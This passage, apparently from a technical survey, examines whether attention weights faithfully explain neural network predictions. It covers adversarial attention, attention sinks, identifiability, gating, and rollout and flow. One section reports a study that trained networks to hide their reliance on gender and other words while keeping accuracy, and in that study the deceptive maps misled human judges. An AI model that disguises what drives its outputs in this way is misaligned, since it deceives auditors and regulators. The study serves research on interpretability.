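The adversarial network meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection to Jain and Wallace's search, because one trained network has to produce the different weights for a whole dataset. For each text, training minimises the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b), \qquad \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) = \sum_j \alpha_{a,j} \ln \frac{\alpha_{a,j}}{\alpha_{b,j}}$$

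The subscript $b$ marks the original network and $a$ marks the adversary. The TVD term keeps their predictions close, while the other term rewards the adversary for putting attention weight where the original put almost none. A larger $\lambda$ places more importance on making the attention weights differ.

Repeating this for many values of $\lambda$ produces a curve of the change in predictions (TVD) against the distance between the attention weights (JSD). If the curve stays low until the JSD is large, the weights can change greatly with little effect on the predictions, which supports the case against attention. If it rises steeply from the start, even a modest change in the weights alters the predictions, which supports the case for attention.

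| $\lambda$ | IMDb: JSD | IMDb: TVD | IMDb: F1 | Diabetes: JSD | Diabetes: TVD | Diabetes: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| 0.0002 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.906 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| 0.0005 | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.905 | 0.494 | 0.029 | 0.759 |
| 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 |

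At $\lambda$ = 0.0008, the IMDb adversary's predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 1.4 percentage points on average (a TVD of 0.014). Its attention weights had a JSD of 0.405 from the original's, slightly more than if two words with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 had swapped them. With a larger $\lambda$, the JSD came close to its maximum, and the adversary still classified reviews better than the network with equal weights.

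Changing the weights affected predictions more on Diabetes. Once the weights were almost entirely different, the network did worse than with equal weights. For patients who had the disease, the curve came close to the shape that supports attention. On SST, by contrast, the weights could change by almost any amount without affecting the predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of the curves had the shape that counts against attention. They confirm that adversarial networks exist for some classification tasks and write that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights. They also found that the weights are considerably harder to change than Jain and Wallace's search suggested. In the review containing the phrase "brilliant and moving performances", the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1 instead of moving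 all the weight to one. From this and the guide test, they concluded that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about words and labels.

Both conclusions fit the data, but we can learn little from either about how faithful the original heat map is. The adversary is a different network with different hidden states, so its existence shows that the predictions do not determine the attention weights, though the original network may still have depended on its own attention weights.

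Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment and found the results hard to interpret. The adversary learns to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes. This may lead it to use the same patterns in the data and so produce similar attention weights. They also could not tell whether a high JSD meant a misleading attention map or another valid one.

### Hiding what a network uses

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary only had to attend somewhere else. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to take attention away from particular words while continuing to use them. They added this penalty to the usual training loss:

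$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \ln\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of words that should appear unimportant. The penalty is 4.6$\lambda$ if these words hold 99% of the attention weight, 0.69$\lambda$ if they hold 50%, and 0.01$\lambda$ if they hold 1%.

One task was to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage the networks to use gender. Another task was to identify a person's gender from a text labelled according to its pronouns. In a sentiment task, they attached an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and penalised attention to the review itself. The table shows the results for $\lambda$ = 0.1, with the total weight on the penalised words in brackets.

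| Task and network | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.000001%) |
| Gender, word vectors with attention | 66.8% | 100% (99.2%) | 99.4% (3.4%) |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (under 0.01%) |

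In most cases the penalty removed nearly all the visible attention with little or no loss of accuracy. Since the networks could not have reached that accuracy without the penalised words, they must still have been using them. The smaller networks lost accuracy on the sentiment task, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect that they had too few parameters to satisfy both the task and the penalty. BERT did not have this problem, even when the penalty applied to whichever head gave the review the most weight.

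Information from the penalised words reached the output in at least two ways. The BiLSTM copied it into the hidden states of neighbouring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to 0 in the trained gender classifier, the classifier still got more than 99% of cases right. The network that applied attention directly to word vectors could not copy information between words, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, so that even small weights gave them a large effect on the output.

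The penalty also worked in tasks that depend more on attention than classification does. When the network had to reverse a sequence of symbols, the weight on the correct symbol fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at 99.8%. In English-to-German translation, a moderate penalty cut the weight on the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0% and lowered the BLEU score only from 24.4 to 23.7. Some attention maps in the sequence tasks were off by one or two positions, much like the German-to-English maps Koehn and Knowles saw in an ordinary system. Other networks put all their attention on the first position. Changing only the random seed could change which workaround appeared.

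Pruthi and colleagues tested whether such maps mislead people by showing three graduate students the occupation classifier's predictions with the attention weights highlighted. The students judged 50 examples from each of three networks: an ordinary one, one trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial loss, and one trained with the penalty. All three networks were about 96% accurate and relied on gender.

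| Training | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust in the highlights, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial loss | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss usually moved all the attention to a single uninformative word, which the students did not find credible. The penalty left the weight on words such as "medicine", so the maps looked reasonable. The study had only three participants, although they agreed almost perfectly. They were also told in the instructions that the highlighted words were thought to be responsible for the prediction, so the study measures how far people are misled if they accept that claim.

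These results are most serious for audits. A company that controls training could make a biased network appear unbiased to a regulator, even while handing over its genuine attention weights. The results provide less evidence about networks that nobody has tried to disguise. Pruthi and colleagues argue that even if ordinary attention weights offer some insight, one would have to know what the network was trained to do before relying on them.

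### Making hidden states more distinct

If attention maps mislead because the hidden states mix words together, one remedy is to train networks that mix them less. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, which had traced part of the problem to LSTM states that point in similar directions, presents two ways to do this. The Diversity LSTM adds the conicity of the hidden states to the training loss, so the network learns to keep them apart. The Orthogonal LSTM instead removes from each new state $\hat{h}_t$ the part that points in the same direction as the sum $m_t$ of the earlier ones:

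$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot m_t}{m_t \cdot m_t}\, m_t$$

On IMDb, the diversity term reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount on most datasets, but it fell further on questions about CNN news articles, from 63.1% to 58.2%. Shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs of both new networks much more than those of the original, and on several datasets their decisions changed after far fewer erasures.

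Some of that improvement follows from the design, since shuffling matters more when the hidden states differ. More independent evidence comes from Yelp reviews, where ordinary attention gave 28.6% of its weight to punctuation, which made up only 11.0% of the tokens. The diversity term reduced the weight on punctuation to 3.1%. Agreement with gradients also rose, from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp and from 0.19 to 0.58 on pairs of questions that might be paraphrases, but it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

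These last figures are Pearson correlations, which compare values instead of ranks and so depend mostly on the words with large values. The ordinary LSTM already reached 0.80 on IMDb, where Jain and Wallace had found a Kendall's tau of only 0.37. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement in long reviews concerns words that hardly matter.

Tutek and Šnajder thought that the networks had too little reason to preserve the original words, because a classifier needs only the label. One of their methods, tying, adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ of the word at its position:

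$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the length of the text and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method hides some words during training and has the network predict them as an additional task. The table shows how much F1 fell when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the additive attention weights of the trained networks. The scores before shuffling are in brackets.

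| Data | Ordinary training | Tying | Predicting hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 (84.2) | 18.0 (83.5) | 15.6 (82.8) |
| AG News | 3.9 (95.9) | 14.6 (95.0) | 6.6 (95.2) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.1 (90.9) | 43.2 (91.4) | 66.0 (91.5) |
| IMDb | 13.4 (88.3) | 43.3 (87.1) | 26.5 (87.5) |
| Anemia | 22.4 (92.4) | 27.6 (91.3) | 37.7 (89.7) |

Tutek and Šnajder consider this fragility an advantage because fewer alternative sets of weights would give the same prediction. To find its cause, they passed each hidden state through the output layer on its own. In ordinary networks, most positions gave nearly the same prediction as the whole text. On AG News, the average position assigned a probability of 0.89 to the predicted class, and tying reduced this to 0.62. Predictions from neutral words thus became closer to neutral, so moving weight onto those words now affected the overall prediction.

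Attaching the word's vector to the hidden state had a much smaller effect on most datasets, perhaps because the network could still use the mixed part. The gains also shrank in some preliminary tests with deeper networks. On IMDb, when tying was used, making the weights equal lowered F1 by 56.2 points with one LSTM layer but by only 7.6 with three. Tutek and Šnajder do not consider their methods foolproof, and they note that most of the datasets lack human labels of the relevant words to check the maps against.

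Another proposal replaces the softmax with a function that gives many positions a weight of exactly 0. This makes the attention map easier to read, but *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* noted in 2020 that nobody had studied in detail whether it is more faithful. Sparse weights do not by themselves undo the mixing in a BiLSTM's hidden states.

### Making attention more stable

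Some researchers have tried to make predictions less sensitive to changes in attention, the opposite of what Tutek and Šnajder wanted. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, used adversarial training. At each step, they calculated the small change to the attention scores that would most increase the network's error, then trained the network to give the right answer despite it. They report that a version designed to sharpen the differences between words performed best on nine of ten tasks, and that its weights correlated more strongly with gradients on all ten.

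Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, set out three requirements for a replacement for ordinary attention. Its predictions should stay close to the original ones, its most highly weighted words should largely be the same, and small changes to its weights should not affect the output. They combined these into one training objective for the new weights $\tilde{w}$:

$$\min_{\tilde{w}} \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D\big(y(\tilde{w}), y(w)\big) + \lambda_2 L_k(w, \tilde{w}) + \lambda_1 \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq R} D\big(y(\tilde{w}), y(\tilde{w} + \delta)\big) \Big]$$

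Here $w$ are the original weights, $y$ is the prediction and $D$ measures the difference between two predictions. $L_k$ is small when the two sets of weights agree on their top $k$ positions. The last term uses the change $\delta$, up to size $R$, that disturbs the prediction most.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the weights stayed the same when they changed the seed, added noise to the word vectors or replaced words with synonyms. When they replaced one word in SST sentences, the attention weights of a BERT classifier changed by a JSD of 0.315 with ordinary attention and by less than 0.00001 with SEAT. The F1 score was almost unchanged, at 0.907 instead of 0.912. SEAT also did better than ordinary attention in tests that removed the highlighted words or kept only those words.

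Stability is useful because it keeps the map from changing after a trivial edit, but the map should change when the network arrives at its prediction differently. In one example, replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" changed an ordinary network's prediction from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive. A map that stayed the same would have hidden this change. SEAT avoided the problem in this example by also keeping the prediction stable, at 98.9% negative. JSD would also be near zero if the weights were almost equal everywhere, so a near-zero value does not show that a map is informative.

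A more basic difficulty is that SEAT has to identify the same words as most important as ordinary attention does. If the original weights highlighted the wrong words, the new weights will tend to highlight them too, and more consistently.

The two aims need not conflict. A network's prediction could stay the same when its attention weights change slightly, yet change when they are completely shuffled. Hu and colleagues tested small disturbances, while Tutek and Šnajder tested replacing all the weights, so their results do not show whether one network can meet both aims.

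## What a single attention weight leaves out

In any attention head, a position's contribution to the output depends on its vector as well as its weight. When Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to pronouns, one of their networks learned vectors with much larger norms for those words, so the pronouns could determine the output even with tiny weights.

### Weight times vector

In a transformer, one head's output for the query at position $i$ is

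$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its attention weight. The part in brackets is the value vector, and $W^O$ is the learned matrix that maps it to the layer's output. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector $f(x_j)$ of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3. The first adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output and the second adds one of length 0.3, over three times as long, although a heat map of the weights would show the first position as more important.

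*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured these lengths in the smaller version of BERT (12 layers of 12 heads) on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length of $f(x)$ averaged 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The largest discrepancy was for BERT's separator marker, to which many heads give a large weight. The more weight a head gave the marker, the shorter the marker's transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied the weight by the vector, they found that the marker contributed little. The correlation was weaker for commas and periods (−0.25). For ordinary words it was only −0.06, so their weights were an incomplete measure of contribution but not systematically reversed.

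BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which a map of the attention weights alone would not show. The rarer a word was, the longer its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas its average attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English, then linked each English word to the German word with either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. With each method, they tried linking the German word to the English word just written and to the one about to be written, because heads in early layers often attend to the counterpart of the first and heads in later layers to that of the second. The table gives the alignment error rate for the best layer, averaged over five training runs.

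| English word to link | By weight | By length of weighted vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word about to be written | 0.477 | 0.414 |
| The word just written | 0.298 | 0.250 |

The alignment programs fast-align and GIZA++ scored 0.284 and 0.210 on the same task. Weighted vectors were better than weights in both rows, but linking each map to the right English word made a bigger difference than adding the lengths.

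Picking the best layer normally requires human alignments to check against. For the word just written, choosing the layer with the longest weighted vectors on average gave an error rate of 0.250, and a user could have found the best layer this way without human alignments. But the same rule gave an error rate of 0.830 for the word about to be written.

The length of a weighted vector is also a limited measure of contribution, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, and later layers may not use what a head adds. A long weighted vector therefore shows that a position contributed to the sum, but not that it affected the prediction.

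### Different weights with the same output

Different attention weights can produce exactly the same head output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and show that they are not identifiable for long texts.

Stack the transformed vectors of all $n$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $T$, and write the weights for one query as a row $a$, so that the head's output is $aT$. A change $d$ to the weights leaves the output the same if

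$$(a + d)\,T = aT, \quad \text{which means} \quad dT = 0$$

The changes that satisfy this equation form the left null space of $T$. Its dimension, the number of independent ways to change the weights, is $n$ minus the rank of $T$, where the rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows. Every row of $T$ comes from a value vector with $d_v$ entries, so the rank is at most $d_v$. A text with more than $d_v$ tokens therefore allows at least $n - d_v$ independent changes. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 128 tokens allows at least 64 independent changes.

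Attention weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, and Brunner and colleagues show in the same paper that some of these changes meet both requirements. Keeping the sum at 1 adds only one more condition, so at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent changes remain. The softmax makes every weight greater than 0, so the weights all stay non-negative if the change is small enough.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, three tokens with one-entry vectors 0, 1 and 2 and weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 1. Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights changes neither their sum nor the output, and the weights stay non-negative for multiples between −0.25 and 0.25. Over this range, the weights go from (0, 1, 0), with all the weight on the middle token, to (0.5, 0, 0.5), with none on it. The range is smaller when a weight that would have to fall is already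 close to 0, so a sharply concentrated attention map usually leaves less room for large changes.

A better objection is that the head must also be able to compute the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that a head obtains its scores by multiplying queries and keys, so the rank of the table of scores cannot exceed the number of entries in a key. They trained a one-layer transformer with 64 entries per key on IMDb reviews, sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and built 1,000 alternative attention maps for each. All the maps met Brunner and colleagues' conditions, but each needed a table of scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

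This makes the problem look smaller than the null space suggests, but doesn't remove it. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their alternatives at random, and a random table nearly always has the highest possible rank, so other alternatives may still satisfy the condition. They also conclude that the weights can be non-unique. Their more reliable remedy is to give the value vectors 512 entries instead of 64, which in practice made the weights unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. On IMDb, with 64 entries per key, this design reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the standard one. Even unique weights don't necessarily measure each token's contribution, because they can multiply vectors of very different lengths.

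The fact that other attention weights can produce the same output undermines the claim that the output required the original weights, but not the claim that the head used them. The same is true of the adversarial weights for BiLSTM classifiers.

### Removing the part that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting from the weights the part that lies in the null space of $T$, and call the remainder effective attention. For BERT, it is identical to raw attention up to 64 tokens and correlates less with it as texts get longer. Raw attention's peak on the separator marker in the middle layers disappears, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements. However, effective attention weights can be negative and do not have to sum to 1, so they are hard to read as shares.

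Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, propose a variant called efficient attention, whose weights do sum to 1. They claim to prove that these weights are never negative, but a small example contradicts this. If three tokens have the one-entry vectors 1, 0 and −1, and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their formula gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

Both methods also discard information about which tokens the head attended to. In the earlier example with the entries 0, 1 and 2, effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4) and efficient attention is one third for each token, whether the head put all its weight on the middle token or none. Both results depend only on the head's output and the vectors available to it. They can show which differences between maps had no effect on the output, but they cannot replace the original map as a record of what the head combined.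 Weighted lengths keep that record, since they are (0, 1, 0) in the first case and (0, 0, 1) in the second.

### Why heads put weight on the first token

In models that generate text, attention sinks are usually at the first token, which is often a special marker for the start of the text. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measured the share of heads whose average weight on the first token was above 0.8 in three Llama 3.1 models. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

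A head's weights must sum to 1 even if the text contains nothing it responds to, but the head can make that weight nearly idle by placing it on a position with a short value vector. This follows from the triangle inequality, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains for diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in many positions at once:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_j v_j \Big\rVert \leq \sum_j \alpha_j \lVert v_j \rVert$$

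If a head puts 0.95 of its weight on a value vector of length 0.1 and the rest on vectors of length 1, its output has length at most 0.145. The residual connection then adds this small output to the vector already at the position, and that vector hardly changes.

Value vectors at the first token are short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared their lengths with that of a typical value vector in the same head, in five open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the model.

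The key at the first token is also short, which should lower its attention score. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the key's direction makes up for this. The score depends on the dot product of the query and the key, which is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. In Llama 3 8B, the queries of other tokens point in much the same direction as the first token's key. The token's meaning hardly matters, since replacing natural text with random tokens reduced the share of heads with an average weight above 0.3 on the first token only from 99% to 91%.

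Some people hide the first token on a heat map and rescale the remaining weights. If a head gives 0.95 to the first token, 0.03 to "dull" and 0.02 to "film", the rescaled map shows 0.6 for "dull" and 0.4 for "film". The two words then seem to receive all of the head's attention, when they received only 0.05 of it.

### How sinks arise in training

Gu and colleagues trained small models of about 60 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, to find out when attention sinks appear. Sinks emerged between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, and they disappeared when the researchers cut the amount of training text far enough. The sink's position also depended partly on the data. After training on texts whose first two tokens were random, the sink moved mostly to the second token.

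Gu and colleagues' most informative experiment gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zeros, so weight on it could not add anything to the output. In the ordinary model, 18% of heads had a sink at the first token. With the extra key, 73% of heads had a sink at that key and none had one at the first token, and the model predicted text equally well. When the zeros were replaced with a fixed vector of large magnitude, the sink moved back to the first token. This is strong evidence that these heads needed somewhere to put weight without affecting the output.

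Xiao and colleagues had tried a similar idea by placing a learned sink token at the start of every training text. In a 160-million-parameter model, the heads consistently concentrated attention on that token and gave less weight to other early tokens.

Gu and colleagues also removed the requirement that weights sum to 1. They replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each position a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%. The validation loss, which measures prediction error, rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. When they rescaled the sigmoid values to sum to 1 in a small model, sinks returned.

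### What sinks may be for

Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks make heads nearly idle, and argue that having many idle heads helps a model. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. In their account, sinks slow this mixing. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B uses a sink selectively. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head adds a lot in the first case and little in the second.

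If sinks serve to limit mixing, models trained on longer texts should develop more of them. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at greater lengths. Sinks also increase with model size in the Llama 3.1 family, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from three models that differ in several ways.

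Researchers tested the start marker's effect on mixing more directly by changing one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread through the hidden states. It spread much more when they removed the marker. This comparison is hard to interpret because removing the marker can also disrupt the model in other ways. In small models they had trained with the marker always present, removing it eliminated the attention sinks but raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

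Researchers have not settled on one explanation for attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes several, including the limits of the softmax, unusually large values in the hidden states, and a role for sinks as fixed reference points in the vector space. Some sinks may not be idle. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work reporting that, in models that process images and text, the sink carries information about the whole input and influences what the model writes. The background patches that Darcet and colleagues found in vision transformers also held information about the whole image. Researchers should therefore measure the value vector and, if possible, change it before dismissing a large weight as idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) takes this approach, combining a condition on the length of the value vector with a causal test.

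### Gated attention and its maps

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a separate switch should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one by multiplying each head's output, entry by entry, by a gate with values between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{o}_i = \sigma(x_i W_\theta) \odot \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The model computes the gate from the hidden state $x_i$ at the query position, using a learned matrix $W_\theta$. The table shows results for models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for any one token. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

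| Gate on the head's output | Average weight on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate value for each entry of each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One value for each head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same values for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Learned but independent of the input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to values between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

A gate that could not close barely affected the sinks, and one that could not respond to the text reduced them only moderately. We would expect this if the heads had been using sinks to switch off for particular inputs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) similarly found that gates for each head or entry eliminated sinks when they depended on the current hidden state, but that static gates did not. The better perplexity also counts against Barbero and colleagues' suggestion that sinks may be a necessary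 side effect of training capable models. They could still be right that models need to limit mixing, since a gate can do that too.

As far as published work shows, nobody has tested whether gated models have attention maps that are easier to read. Qiu and colleagues measured prediction, training stability and performance on long texts. Later work has concentrated on the mechanism. For example, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating also weakens the training signal passing through the first token's value vector.

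With less weight on the first token, differences between the other words should be easier to see. But the attention map doesn't show the gate. If a head gives a name a weight of 0.8 and every entry of the head's gate is 0.02, the name contributes almost nothing, even though its weight on the map is large. Such cases may be common, because the average gate value in the best model was only 0.116. In a model without gates, a large weight on the first token would at least have been a sign that the head was inactive.

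## Combining attention across heads and layers

Fully explaining one head explains only a small part of a deep transformer. Finding which words led to an answer requires following information through every layer. The attention maps nearest the output are not a reliable guide on their own, because the vectors there already mix information from many positions.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained a transformer with 6 layers of 8 heads to predict, from the beginning of a sentence, whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it must rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". The transformer was right 96% of the time. It made its prediction from the final vector of an extra classification token, so Abnar and Zuidema examined that token's attention weights, averaged over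 heads.

The researchers measured each word's importance by replacing it with an unknown-word marker and recording the change in the probability of the right answer. The rank correlation between the attention weights and these importance scores was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the examples they plotted, the weights above the third layer were almost uniform.

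### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. The simpler one, attention rollout, multiplies the attention maps of successive layers. Let $W_\ell$ be the map of layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads, and let $I$ be the identity matrix, which leaves each position's information where it is. Rollout averages the two to account for the residual connection, then multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

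$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Take two tokens and two layers:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging with the identity matrix gives:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

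The second layer's attention map gives token 2 a weight of 0.8 from position 1. But information from token 2 can reach position 1 through either position of the first layer, and rollout adds the two routes: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. Token 1 gets the remaining 0.62, so it now ranks above token 2. Without the identity matrices, token 2 would have received 0.52 and still ranked first. The ranking can therefore depend on how one accounts for the residual connections.

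Rollout assumes that half of every layer's output comes from the residual connection, at every position. This cannot be right for layers where most heads use an attention sink, because those heads add very little. Rollout also ignores differences between value vectors, treats all heads as equally important, and leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. For these reasons, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "information flow" to mean only what the multiplied maps describe, not the exact path of the hidden states.

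In models that generate text, rollout exaggerates the first token's importance. That token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it as the layers' matrices are multiplied stays there. Suppose every later position gives the first token half of its attention, roughly what Qiu and colleagues measured in their model without gates. Averaging with the identity matrix reduces that weight to 0.25. Over 32 layers, the share left for all the other tokens is 0.75³², or about 0.01%.

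Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without this restriction, but they warned of the bias and advised normalising by the number of tokens each position can see. *AtMan* (2023) reports poor results for an adapted version of rollout in generative models. On SQuAD, a set of questions about text passages, this version had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's method, which alters attention and observes the effect on the output.

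### Attention flow

Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's other method, starts from the same averaged maps but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. The narrowest pipe on a route limits how much can pass. In the example, two routes connect position 1 to token 2. The route through the first layer's position 1 can carry 0.1 and the route through its position 2 can carry 0.4, for a total of 0.5. For token 1 the total is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The two totals add up to more than 1 because each is the maximum for that token alone. In deeper networks the routes share pipes, so a maximum-flow algorithm has to find the largest total.

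The table shows how well the classification token's scores at the last layer matched other measures of importance. The model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on the film-review sentences in SST.

| Scores | Blank-out, verb model | Gradients, verb model | Gradients, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

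Both methods improved greatly on last-layer attention in the verb model. However, raw attention in the first layer had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out scores, so combining all six layers gained almost nothing over using the first layer alone. In DistilBERT, none of the scores correlated much with the gradients.

The correlations also seem sensitive to the rank of one special token. In the first layer, the correlation with blank-out fell from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout, although the two differ only by the identity matrix, which raises the classification token's own weight and leaves the other tokens in the same order.

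Flow relies on the same assumptions as rollout about residual connections, value vectors and feed-forward layers, but requires much more computation. Abnar and Zuidema say its running time is proportional to the fourth power of the text length, so doubling the length can increase the running time up to 16-fold. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, considered it too slow for large-scale evaluation, and *AtMan* rules it out for large language models.

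### When flows are Shapley values

Flow has a theoretical argument in its favour. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, connect it to a standard way of dividing credit among the members of a group. The Shapley value of member $i$ is the amount that $i$ adds to the group's payoff $v$ on joining, averaged over all $n!$ orders in which the members could join:

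$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i) \big]$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of members who joined before $i$. The Shapley value avoids the problem that leave-one-out has with repeated words. If the right label has a payoff of 1 and either of two uses of "awful" is enough to produce it, each use gets 0.5 because it comes before the other in half of the orders. The Shapley value is the only division of credit that gives nothing to members who never change the payoff, treats interchangeable members equally, and adds each member's credits when payoffs are added.

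Raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values unless all positions receive equal attention. In their proof, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use the sum of all attention weights as the payoff, because Shapley values must add up to the payoff. The weights of each position that attends to others sum to 1, so adding that position increases the payoff by 1, regardless of which positions are already included. Its Shapley value must therefore be 1, however much attention it receives. Input tokens attend to nothing, so their Shapley values must be 0, even though they receive attention. Rollout scores are not Shapley values either.

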